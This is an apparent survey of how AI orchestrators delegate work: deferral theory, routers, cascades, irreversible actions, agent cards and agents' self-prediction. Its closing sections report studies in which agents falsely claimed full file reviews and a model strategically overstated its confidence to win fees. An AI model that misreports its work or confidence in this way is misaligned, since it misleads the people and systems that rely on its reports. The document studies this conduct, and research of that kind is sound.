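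Their CIFAR-10 test used simulated experts whose knowledge overlapped heavily. The figures are the percentage of images that the whole system classified correctly:

| Training method | 8 experts | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate expert estimates | 91.8 | 91.9 |
| No deferral | 91.0 | 90.8 |
| Yes-or-no predictors for answers and experts | 90.1 | 88.0 |
| Winner-take-all | 85.8 | 85.9 |
| Shared scale | 81.5 | 71.2 |

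Every older method did worse than never deferring, and the new one gained only about a point. Deferral helped much more when the experts were people. With human labels for the same kind of images, the new method scored 96.2%, compared with about 89% for the classifier alone. The older methods scored between 94.6% and 96.0%, so the choice of loss mattered much less with human experts.

The test closest to delegation between AI systems used five trained models as experts on Covertype, a dataset for predicting forest type from map data. The models' mistakes differed enough that a perfect chooser would have beaten the best model by 9.8 percentage points. Montreuil and colleagues' system scored 93.4%, against 92.9% for a classifier trained without experts. But its own classifier scored 94.1% when it answered everything, so deferring lowered the score. Valid probabilities at the theoretical minimum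 evidently do not guarantee that a trained system will pick the right model.

The repair also brings learning to defer much closer to routing. If each part has its own network, the loss splits into independent problems. For each expert, the problem is to train a classifier that predicts that expert's success, as many routers do. Joint training can still add a network that all the parts share. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, sharing a network raised accuracy from about 95.5% to 95.9%.

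### How well the theory fits AI agents

Most of this theory assumes classification, experts that do not change, and a record of every expert's answer to the same training inputs. An orchestrator that delegates a programming task has no list of K possible answers, so it cannot use max_k η_k as its own chance of success. It could instead treat itself as one more expert and train a classifier to predict whether it will succeed. The part of the theory that deals with experts is easier to apply, because it needs only a pass or fail for each attempt or, in Montreuil and colleagues' general version, a graded penalty between 0 and 1. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) extends the theory to numerical predictions, but predicting a number is still far from producing a research report or a working program.

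Collecting every expert's answers is cheap for images but expensive for agents. One run of SWE-Bench Verified with Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs $600, so running ten candidates at that price would cost $6,000.

Retraining the delegator's own model may be impractical too. Mao therefore also analyses *two-stage* training, which leaves a finished predictor alone and trains only the deferral rule. The predictor then can't adapt to its experts, but this may matter little. When Montreuil and colleagues used separate networks, the results of one-stage and two-stage training differed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

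Some agent systems keep their experts fixed. *SearchSwarm* (2026) describes Agent Swarm, in which the developers of Kimi used reinforcement learning to train the main agent to allocate tasks and kept the subagents' weights frozen. The main agent learns by trial and error which allocations work, but only for those particular subagents.

### Experts that come and go

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumptions of a fixed pool of experts and a full record of answers. In each round, the system receives an input and a list of available experts. It either answers or defers to one of them, then learns only whether the option it chose was right. It sometimes picks an option at random because it would otherwise learn nothing about the ones it avoids.

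They define *regret* as the total loss beyond that of the best fixed deferral policy in hindsight, and prove that after T rounds it grows no faster than T^(2/3). The bound on average regret per round therefore halves each time the number of rounds grows eightfold. The proof assumes that a simple linear model can represent the best policy, and the bound gets looser as the number of answers and experts grows.

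In the main test, the system sorted 100,000 news stories into four topics with help from three simulated experts, whose specialities and availability changed along the way. It kept choosing experts that were mostly right at the time. Unlike the older theory, it doesn't need a complete table of who can do what. But an orchestrator with a few dozen subtasks would have far fewer rounds to learn from.

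### Experts with limited capacity

A good expert may also be busy. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that can send questions to a queue of human experts. Let c_e be the cost of a wrong answer, and M the full cost of one more deferral, including the extra waiting it causes for later questions. The system should defer when the model's chance of being right is below

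1 − M/c_e.

As the queue grows, M rises and the threshold falls, so the system accepts answers that it would have sent for review if the queue were shorter. In the experiments, the penalty was 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. If questions never had to wait, the threshold would be 0.75. But the experts could complete a review in only 35% of rounds, which kept the threshold at or below 0.69 even when the queue was empty.

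The system has to estimate the model's chance of being right, but it receives the correct answer only for questions it defers. If the estimate becomes too high early on, the system stops deferring and never gets the answers that would reveal the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a deliberately low estimate until enough reviews have come back.

The model answered each question 20 times, and the rate at which its answers agreed served as a signal of confidence. On a set of medical exam questions, a Qwen model with four billion parameters was right only 79% of the time when all 20 answers agreed. A system that treated the agreement rate as the chance of being right had between 20 and 65 times as much regret on these questions as the best system that learned from reviews.

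Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right, which reduces the problem to Chow's rule with a threshold that varies with the queue. If subagents can make mistakes, the delegator would need to estimate their accuracy as well as their waiting time.

### Experts who need more information

An orchestrator partly controls a subagent's chance of success because it chooses what information the subagent gets. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses an expert and an extra source of information together, before it sees what the source contains. For each expert, the system finds the source with the lowest expected error plus fee, with "no source" as one of the options. It then compares the experts, each paired with its best option.

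For example, suppose expert A is wrong 30% of the time, but only 10% of the time when given a certain document. Expert B is wrong 20% of the time with or without it. If an error adds 1 to the loss and fetching the document adds 0.05, the expected loss is 0.15 for A with the document and 0.20 for B alone, so the system should choose A with the document. If the system had compared the experts only without the document, it would have chosen B.

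A system that learns which expert to use and whether to give it a source can choose wrongly if it is trained with a simple product of two losses. Suppose expert 1 has a penalty of 0.10 without a source and 0.90 with one, and expert 2 has a penalty of 0.20 either way. The right choice is expert 1 without a source. But one natural product loss gives each expert a score of twice the square root of its two penalties multiplied together, which is 0.60 for expert 1 and 0.40 for expert 2. The system picks expert 2, which has the lower score, because expert 1's score includes the high penalty for a source that the right choice doesn't use.

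The proposed alternative estimates each combination's error rate separately for inputs that a reference expert gets right and inputs it gets wrong. If the reference expert fails 20% of the time, and a combination fails on 10% of the inputs the reference gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong, the combination's overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. This helps when training data is incomplete, because the reference expert's result is available on every example, even those that lack the paid sources. When every source was available in training, the method had the lowest average loss at every fee tested, both on FEVER, a fact-checking task with retrieved passages, and on a task where the system could buy sensitive personal attributes. These tests offered a short list of sources, whereas an orchestrator that writes its own instructions has an almost unlimited choice of what to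 include.

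## Trying a cheap agent first and checking its work

A *cascade* gives the task to a cheap model, checks the result, and passes the task to a stronger model only if the result looks unreliable. Routers and deferral rules instead estimate an agent's chance of success before it starts.

Trying the cheap agent first lets the delegator check things that are hard to forecast, such as whether a program compiles and passes its tests. A cascade can also handle kinds of subtasks that have no logged results, as long as someone can check the output. The drawback is that the delegator sometimes pays for a cheap attempt and then discards it.

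### FrugalGPT

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, built an early cascade of commercial language models. The system queries the models in order, and a small scoring model uses the question and each answer to rate the answer's reliability from 0 to 1. Each model except the last has a *deferral threshold*. If the score is above the threshold, the system returns the answer. Otherwise, it sends the question to the next model. Chen and colleagues chose the models and thresholds together to maximize accuracy on training questions within a budget.

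In one test, the system had to tell from a news headline which way the price of gold was moving. It asked GPT-J first and accepted answers that scored above 0.96. Otherwise it tried J1-L, with a threshold of 0.37, and finally GPT-4. This cost 80% less than using GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate. The cascade could beat GPT-4 because, on about 6% of all headlines, GPT-4 was wrong and a cheap model was right.

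These models are long obsolete, and the scoring model works poorly with newer ones. Massa and Cristofanilli ran a public version of the cascade with three models from 2026, and it answered 69.4% of questions correctly at $0.0041 per question. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the middle model in that cascade, answered 73.7% correctly on its own at $0.0029. Nobody had retrained the scorer for the new models, and a third of the answers it accepted came from the weakest one.

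### What the checker contributes

Suppose a cheap model costs 1 per task and succeeds on 70% of tasks, while a strong model costs 5 and succeeds on 95%. A free checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 tasks, the cheap model gets 70 right and 30 wrong, and the checker accepts 63 of the right answers and six of the wrong ones. The other 31 tasks go to the strong model, which solves 95% of them if its failures are independent of the cheap model's results and the checker's decisions. Trying the cheap model first therefore costs an average of 1 + 0.31 × 5 = 2.55 per task and gives a right answer 0.63 + 0.31 × 0.95 ≈ 92.5% of the time.

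The last column shows the average value minus cost when a right answer is worth 10:

| Option | Cost | Right | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 1 | 70% | 6.0 |
| Strong model alone | 5 | 95% | 4.5 |
| Cascade | 2.55 | 92.5% | 6.7 |
| Cascade whose checker accepts 60% of wrong answers | 1.95 | 81% | 6.2 |
| Cascade whose strong model solves 80% of escalated tasks | 2.55 | 88% | 6.2 |

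With the first checker, the cascade is the best choice when a right answer is worth between about 7 and 96. Above that, the strong model's extra accuracy is worth its full price. With the weaker checker, the range shrinks to between about 9 and 22. The models haven't changed, but the weaker checker lets through 18 wrong answers per 100 tasks instead of six. The cost also falls because fewer tasks reach the strong model, so an operator who tracks only cost would think the cascade had improved.

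The table's last row drops the assumption of independence. Tasks that defeat the cheap model tend to be hard for the strong one too, so its average success rate is too optimistic for the tasks it actually receives. (If it solves only 80% of them, it can solve at most 94% of all the tasks, so the 95% must have come from an easier set.)

The checker's competence now matters more than the cheap model's. Before the attempt, the delegator estimates a 0.70 probability that the cheap model will answer correctly. After the better checker's verdict, that estimate rises to 0.91 for an accepted answer and falls to 0.23 for a rejected one. With the weaker checker, the estimates are 0.78 and 0.37, so the delegator learns much less from the verdict.

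The cheap model's ability still matters, especially if the delegator lets it retry. Suppose it succeeds on only 10% of attempts at a type of task. In 100 attempts, even the better checker accepts nine right answers and 18 wrong ones, so two-thirds of the accepted answers are wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves a similar result for sampled solutions to math problems. The more attempts a model needs before an answer passes an imperfect checker, the more likely that answer is to be wrong. Human experts found the same pattern when they re-marked accepted answers.

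A delegator should therefore limit retries and then change something. *Escalate on Failure* (2026) tests a schedule for writing code in which one model gets four tries, then four more with its reasoning mode turned on. The model tries again only when its code fails the tests.

### When a confidence threshold is enough

Many cascades have no separate checker and rely on the cheap model's confidence, such as the probability it assigns to its answer. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out when this is good enough. For a task x, let η_1(x) and η_2(x) be the chances that the cheap and strong models are right. The best rule is to escalate when

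η_2(x) − η_1(x) > c,

where c is the cost of the strong model in units where an error costs 1. This is the decision rule from the start, except that the delegator has already paid for the cheap attempt, so that cost no longer counts.

A confidence threshold uses only η_1. It works as well as the full rule if η_1 and η_1 − η_2 rank tasks in the same order, as they do when the strong model is equally reliable on every task.

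A threshold on the cheap model's confidence can fail because it has to treat two tasks the same way when the cheap model is equally likely to get them right. Suppose a right answer is worth 10 and the strong model costs 5, so c = 0.5. The cheap model has a 0.4 chance on each of two tasks, while the strong model has a 0.95 chance on the first and 0.45 on the second. Escalating raises the chance of a right answer by 0.55 on the first task and 0.05 on the second, so it is worth the cost only on the first.

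Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three situations where this is likely. The stronger model may be good at only some tasks. The recorded answers may contain random errors, so neither model can do well on them. The new tasks may also differ from those used to measure confidence. In these situations, they recommend training a small model to predict how much escalation would help, using tasks that both models have attempted. In ordinary classification tests, confidence alone was hard to beat.

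### Routing and cascading as one decision

Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, extended this reasoning to any number of models. After each attempt, their system updates its estimates and compares stopping now with running one or more further models. It scores each option as

expected quality of the best answer − λ × total cost,

where λ sets how much the operator cares about cost. If stopping has the highest score, the system returns the answer it has.

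The usual threshold is a special case of this rule. It is optimal only if tasks with the same latest score should get the same decision, which is true when the later models' expected quality and cost are the same for every task. This fits the two-model result, where a threshold was safe when the strong model was equally reliable on every task.

Dekoninck and colleagues also combine routing and cascading in *cascade routing*, which can start with any model, skip some, or go back to a cheaper one if an expensive model's answer looks bad.

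They conclude that a cascade is worthwhile only when judging a finished answer is much more informative than forecasting. In the earlier example, if a free forecast were as accurate as the better checker, a router could send the same 31 tasks straight to the strong model. It would be right just as often, but would cost 0.69 × 1 + 0.31 × 5 = 2.24 instead of 2.55, because it would skip the wasted cheap attempts.

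Two of their tests show opposite extremes. On SWE-Bench, a set of real software bugs, they assumed that the system could run the benchmark's own tests on each attempt, which makes the check perfect. The other test mixed mathematics and coding questions, used models that specialised in one or the other, and told the system which benchmark each question came from. The scores average the share of tasks solved over a range of budgets:

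| Method | SWE-Bench, ten models | Mathematics and coding |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing models without looking at the task | 40.5 | 45.2 |
| Routing | 40.5 | 58.2 |
| Cascade with a threshold | 38.5 | 47.0 |
| Cascade with the full rule | 53.2 | 48.7 |
| Cascade routing | 54.2 | 58.2 |

The SWE-Bench column is strong evidence for trying an agent first, since forecasts there were no better than forecasts that ignored the task. The threshold cascade did badly even with a perfect check, because with a pass-or-fail result it can only accept the first attempt regardless of the result or continue until one passes. The full rule can also stop when further attempts are unlikely to be worth their cost.

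Cascade routing led the other methods by at most 1.2 points on ordinary question sets, where neither forecasts nor checks were accurate, because a better strategy helps little when the estimates are poor.

### How many stages to use

A cascade can have more than two models, but the extra ones rarely help. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) searched for the best cascades from a pool of eight models, using five sets of questions and nine kinds of confidence score. The best pair beat the best single model at the same budget by an average of 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points. Allowing three, four or five models did not improve on the best pair in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest improvement was 0.43 points.

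Overfitting explains part of this, because longer cascades have more settings to tune. But even when Bouchard tuned and tested cascades on the same questions, a third model added less than one point at any budget on four of the five sets.

The rest of the explanation concerns what the confidence score measures. Let a_1 be the cheap model's accuracy and a_2 the strong model's. AUROC_1 is how well the score separates the cheap model's right answers from its wrong ones, and AUROC_2 is how well the same score does this for the strong model. Averaged over all escalation rates, the accuracy gained over escalating tasks at random is

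a_1(1 − a_1)(AUROC_1 − ½) − a_2(1 − a_2)(AUROC_2 − ½).

If the cheap model's accuracy is 0.70, the strong model's is 0.95, and AUROC_1 is 0.85, the gain is 7.4 points when the score is unrelated to the strong model's success. The gain falls to about 5.5 points if AUROC_2 is 0.9. The second term is a penalty because, when the score mostly reflects difficulty, the system escalates tasks that the strong model will also fail.

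Bouchard tested this with simulated scores that had an AUROC of 0.9. When the scores reflected only whether the current model was right, a third model added between 0.4 and 1.1 points on four of the five sets. When the scores also reflected difficulty that the models shared, the gain disappeared, although the AUROC was the same. The real scores in the best two-model cascades had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.80, so a delegator with two models would probably gain more from a better check than from a third model.

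### Giving up early

If a task is too hard for both models, it may be best to stop after the first attempt. In the running example, a right answer is worth 10 and the strong model costs 5, so the strong model is not worth running when its chance of success is below 0.5, even if the cheap model's answer is useless.

Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025), in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, gave the cheap model two confidence thresholds. The cascade returns answers above the higher threshold, escalates those between the two, and declines to answer below the lower one. They compared this design on six sets of questions with cascades in which only the last model could decline, using a loss that adds up errors, cost and unanswered questions, weighted by how much the user minds each.

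Early abstention reduced this loss by 2.2% on average. It cut cost by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%, but raised abstentions by 4.1%. The results depended heavily on the models. On grade-school mathematics, the loss fell by 12% when a 1-billion-parameter Llama model came before a 405-billion-parameter one, but rose by 12% for a pair of Qwen models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Instead of abandoning a subtask, an orchestrator can also split it differently.

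### A cascade and a router on coding tasks

Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, compared the two approaches on agent work. They ran a small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and a large one, GLM-4.7, on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, then used the records of 466 tasks to calculate what different strategies would have cost. Flash solved 62% of the easy tasks, 36% of the medium ones and 2% of the hard ones, while the large model solved 77%, 68% and 36%.

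In the cascade, Flash tries every task first. If it runs out of time or its patch fails the tests, the large model starts the task from scratch. The router sends hard tasks straight to the large model.

| Strategy | GPU-hours | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Large model only | 2,585 | 71.2% |
| Timeout cascade | 2,160 | 73.4% |
| Router | 2,122 | 73.4% |

The cascade saved 16.4% and the router 17.9%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the cascade is the better default, because it needs no training and saves nearly as much.

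The result is weaker evidence about learned routers than it seems, because Zhou and colleagues gave their router human estimates of how long each task would take a programmer instead of training it. The router also escalated Flash's failures, as the cascade did, so the two strategies differed only on the 38 hard tasks. A router that could predict which medium tasks Flash would fail might save considerably more.

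The cascade also benefited from checking patches with the same tests that determine whether a task counts as solved, so it never accepted a wrong patch. A delegator with only a project's existing tests would accept some wrong patches. The time limit contributed little, since the cheapest setting was two hours, already the maximum for every run.

The cascade also took longer, averaging 84.5 minutes per task compared with 41.6 for the large model alone. With a 30-minute limit for Flash, the average was 65.5 minutes. The delay may be acceptable for background work, but not for a programmer waiting for the result.

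### Paying again at every step

An agent may call a model dozens of times in one run. Massa and Cristofanilli argue that cascades are wasteful in this setting, because each call starts again with the cheapest model even if that model just failed. In their test of FrugalGPT, rejected answers added 47% to the cost of the accepted ones. Each rejection also makes the user wait for another model.

Massa and Cristofanilli were promoting a rival router, and their own figures do not show that cascades cost more in total. They put the cost of 20 calls at $0.08 with the FrugalGPT cascade, $0.44 with their router at its highest-quality setting, and $0.61 with the best single model, though FrugalGPT was much less accurate. At similar prices, their router scored 74.1% for $0.0065 per call and cascade routing scored 73.4% for $0.0061, although cascade routing would cost about $0.0087 if it ran the models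 one after another. The router's small advantage is uncertain because they tuned the router on the same dataset but did not tune the cascades on any of it.

The waste also stays the same share of the bill however long the run is. In the running example, rejected cheap attempts account for 0.31 of the 2.55 spent per step, or 12%. The objection is more serious when the cheap model costs nearly as much as the strong one or fails most of the time.

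A delegator can reduce the waste by judging the run as a whole. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A small model acts by default, and two lightweight classifiers monitor its recent reasoning and actions. If one detects signs that the small model is stuck, such as repeated clicks, a large model takes the next step. The other detects when a meaningful part of the task is complete. The large model then compares screenshots from before and after that part, and takes over if the work has drifted from the user's goal.

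On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, Kimi K2.5 alone succeeded 60.1% of the time at $0.132 per task, and a small model called EvoCUA-8B alone succeeded 43.3% of the time. Together, with EvoCUA-8B doing about 60% of the steps, they succeeded 58.2% of the time at $0.051 per task. With checks at fixed intervals instead, the success rate was 55.1% at $0.07 per task, so the timing of the checks mattered.

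The classifier for being stuck scored 91.5% and the one for completed parts scored 62.0%, on a scale that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 100% is perfect. Drift is harder to catch because each action looks reasonable on its own.

The working model can also decide for itself when to hand over. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) finds that the cost of this approach depends mainly on how well calibrated the model is about its own success.

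### Actions that cannot be undone

In Zhou and colleagues' cascade, the large model could start from the original files, without the small model's changes. After many agent actions, a fresh start like this isn't possible. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that someone can discard a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent's early mistake may limit every later attempt to correct it.

Suppose that in the running example each failed attempt also does damage worth 10, perhaps because the agent emails the wrong client. The cascade's average value falls from 6.7 to 3.5, while the strong model's falls only from 4.5 to 4.0, so the delegator should use the strong model from the start. The checker can't prevent the damage because it reviews the email only after the agent has sent it. In 7% of all tasks, it also rejects correct work by the cheap model, and the strong model then sends the email again.

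*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that try to make failed attempts reversible. SagaLLM plans in advance how to undo each step and runs these undo actions in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS has a separate agent that records completed actions and undoes them. Such systems are uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found any rollback method in only 27, and fewer still could reverse an outside effect such as a payment.

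A delegator cannot rely on a tool's labels to show which actions are safe to try. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 agent tools into five levels of reversibility. For 118 of the 481 tools they could compare, the level implied by the tool's labels differed from their draft rating. Their experiments with files and databases also showed that recovery depends on whether the system saved the earlier state and what has changed since.

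The orchestrator can often have work checked before it takes effect. The cheap agent drafts an email or edits a copy of the database, and the orchestrator sends the email or replaces the original only after the checker has examined the result. When this isn't possible, the orchestrator has to judge the agent's competence before the agent acts.

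## Asking the candidate how well it will do

An orchestrator that needs an estimate before the work begins can ask the candidate for one. The candidate may have information that isn't in any log, such as which tools it has, what it has already read, and how much other work it is doing. Asking takes one short model call, and a newly released agent can answer as easily as one with a long history.

The candidate's answer is useful only if it can estimate its own chance of success accurately and reports that estimate honestly. Language models have trouble estimating their chances, and an agent that benefits from being chosen has a reason to report dishonestly.

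### Bids in the Contract Net

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) described how computers in a network could find the right machine for a task by asking for bids. A machine with a task to hand out acts as the task's manager and announces it. Machines that could do the task reply with bids, and the manager awards the contract to the most suitable bidder. The winner may split the task and become a manager itself.

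In Smith's example, sensors and processors spread over a large area build a map of vehicle traffic. A processor needs sensor data, so it broadcasts a short description of the task, the conditions for bidding (having a sensor and being in area A), the information each bid should include, and a deadline. One machine replies with its position and a list of its three sensors. The processor awards that machine a contract naming the two sensors to use.

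A bid of this kind contains facts about the bidder but no probability of success. The manager estimates each bidder's chances using a ranking procedure that a programmer writes for each type of task. This avoids relying on the bidder's opinion of itself, but it works only when a few checkable facts largely determine who will succeed.

Under the protocol, only idle machines bid, so a bid also shows that the bidder has time for the work. If nobody bids, the manager can request an immediate reply, and each machine answers that it is busy, is ineligible, or ranks other tasks higher. The manager can then decide whether to wait or loosen its conditions. A bidder can also list something it lacks, such as a particular procedure, which the manager then sends with the award.

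Smith's machines were all working on one shared problem, so they had no motive to exaggerate.

### Agent cards

Agents from different companies now advertise their abilities through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for delegating work. Google released it in April 2025, and Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support it. Each agent publishes an *agent card*, a small file at a fixed web address, which Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* calls "a self-describing manifest". According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the card must give the agent's name, description, version, connection details, technical capabilities, input and output formats, and skills. Each skill has a name, description and tags, but the card has no standard field for a success rate.

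A2A assumes that a delegator cannot see the other agent's model, tools, memory or plan, so the delegator depends heavily on that agent's card. Ghumare explains that routing agents read the skills on the card when deciding where to send work, and describes the example requests listed there as "closer to product copy than to documentation". The protocol enforces some technical claims, such as by requiring an agent whose card does not offer push notifications to return an error if someone requests them. But it has no similar way to enforce a claim that an agent writes good database migrations.

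A card is also less specific than a Contract Net bid, because its owner writes it before the subtask exists. The card can help a delegator find agents that might do the work, but the delegator still has to estimate how likely each one is to succeed.

### Whether models can predict their own success

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

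Barkan and colleagues then tested whether experience helps. They offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, which it could accept or decline. Success earned $1 and failure cost $1, and the model could see the results of earlier contracts. The model could solve about half of the tasks, so it would earn nothing on average by accepting every contract, and $0.50 per contract offered if it predicted its own success perfectly.

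By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers and making a profit, while GPT-4.1 had barely changed its decisions and earned roughly nothing. Sonnet had become more cautious, which let it benefit from its existing ability to tell which tasks it could do. That ability had not improved. All the models continued to predict success rates above 50%, even after failing half the time. Their decisions were reasonable given their estimates, so the estimates were the main problem.

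In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer tasks from SWE-Bench Verified and gave a new estimate after every tool call. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and slowly on tasks they would fail, so late in the run it was high on both. Models that reason before answering did no better than the others.

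*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found larger errors on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success on each task. For the estimate before the attempt, it could read the code but not run or change it. For the estimate afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the attempt | AUROC before | AUROC after |
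|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Gemini's estimates before the attempt averaged 99%. In the first example, where delegating was the better choice if the chance of success was above 70%, an orchestrator that relied on these estimates would delegate almost everything. At Gemini's true success rate of 22%, it would average 10 × 0.22 − 1 = 1.2 per task, compared with 6 for doing the work itself.

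Reviewing the patch did not improve discrimination and may have made it worse, though the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. On one task, the agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because the solution required knowing the exact name of a browser setting. After reading a patch that looked sensible, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch was wrong.

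Asking several candidates doesn't solve the problem, because they tend to make the same mistake. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the attempts on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

Estimates fell during the run, whereas those of Barkan and colleagues' Sonnet models rose. Opus 4.5's average dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, perhaps partly because the prompt asked about signs of confusion. These estimates were no more useful to a delegator, because they fell slightly more on runs that succeeded than on runs that failed.

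These models are at least about a year old, and newer ones may predict their own performance better. The trend among Claude models gives some reason to expect this, but the other two families showed no such trend, which suggests that self-prediction does not automatically improve as models become more capable.

### Training an agent to foresee failure

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small Qwen model to make better predictions. The agent carries out household tasks in a text-based simulation. With every action, it states a probability c that the whole attempt will succeed. When the attempt ends, Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the main part of the reward for each step's estimate is

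1 − (c − Y)².

If the agent's true chance of success is p and it reports c, its average reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest when c = p. An agent with a 0.3 chance receives an average reward of 0.79 if it reports 0.3, but only 0.54 if it reports 0.8. A rule that gives the highest average reward for reporting the true probability is called a *proper scoring rule*. This one is based on the Brier score, a common measure of forecast error.

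An agent's confidence can match its results without foresight. Failed attempts tend to last longer, for example, so an agent could seem to foresee failure just by lowering its estimate with each step. On recorded household runs, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output had an AUROC of 0.79, higher than the trained agent's 0.68.

Hathidara therefore separated the possible sources of the agent's success. Comparing the agent's average confidence across tasks shows whether it is less confident on harder ones. Comparing its confidence in successful and failed attempts at the same task removes the effect of difficulty, and doing so at the same step number also removes the effect of time.

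When the agent trained on its own live attempts, its overall AUROC in the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the reward. It mainly got better at recognising which tasks it would fail. It did not get measurably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, except in the early steps of a second set of text games. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, but much of this drop came from learning that success was rare, as the agent still solved only about 20% of the household tasks.

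Before handing over a subtask, a delegator needs the candidate to predict which tasks it will fail. These predictions are less useful for deciding whether to stop an attempt already under way. A router trained on the same results might learn to rank the tasks equally well without asking the candidate anything.

### Reports of finished work

A delegator could correct a candidate's predictions by comparing them with its results, but the candidate's own account of those results is unreliable. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models on file-review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service, and compared their final reports with records of what they had read. The files always fitted within the model's context, and a file counted as read if the agent saw even one line found only in that file.

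In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its report was misleading because it either claimed a full review or failed to mention the gap. Models differed in how they misled:

| Model | Incomplete runs | Claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
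| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56% | 40% | 4% |

The last three columns are shares of the incomplete runs. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of these defects, while agents that had looked at every file missed 32%.

In a separate experiment with six models, requiring the agent to use subagents led to more complete reviews. But when a review was incomplete, 83% to 100% of the reports were misleading, depending on the model. Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to be demanding, so agents may overclaim less on small subtasks. Still, a delegator that accepts such reports will log some failures as successes and overestimate the candidate next time.

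### The Confidence Game

Even an agent that knows its chance of success may not report it. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this as a two-round game between a user and an agent. In each round, the agent receives a task and privately learns whether it is easy or hard. In the main experiment, its chance of success is 0.85 on an easy task and 0.15 on a hard one, and it reports one of those two numbers.

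The user then either pays the agent 0.10 to do the task or does it herself, which always works but takes effort worth 0.50. A completed task is worth 1. By the usual decision rule, she should delegate when the agent's chance of success is above 1 − (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.60.

The agent keeps the fee even if it fails. Honest agents always report the truth, while strategic agents report whatever earns them the most in fees over both rounds. The user doesn't know which type she has, or how often its tasks are easy. She updates her beliefs after each round, but she has to delegate to see whether the agent succeeds.

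Honest reporting by everyone cannot be an *equilibrium*, a situation in which neither side gains by changing its strategy. If the user expected every agent to be honest, she would take a high report as proof of an easy task and blame any failure on bad luck, since even easy tasks fail 15% of the time. An agent with a hard task could therefore report 0.85, collect the fee and lose no trust when it failed.

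In the second round, a strategic agent has no future fees to protect, so it reports high whenever this can win the fee. In the first round, it always reports high if its reputation is good enough that the user would still trust it after a failure. If one failure would end her trust, it may report high on only some of the hard tasks, unless it cares mostly about the immediate fee. Strategic agents also sometimes hide their confidence on easy tasks, but only if the user believes honest agents are a minority.

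Arghal and colleagues then gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They told it its true chance of success, so it could not misreport through ignorance. Across 4,000 trials, it claimed high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, which it would probably fail, and low confidence on fewer than 2% of the easy ones. When the user was certain to accept a high report, the model put the chance at only 68% on average, so it would have overstated its confidence more often if it had predicted her behavior better.

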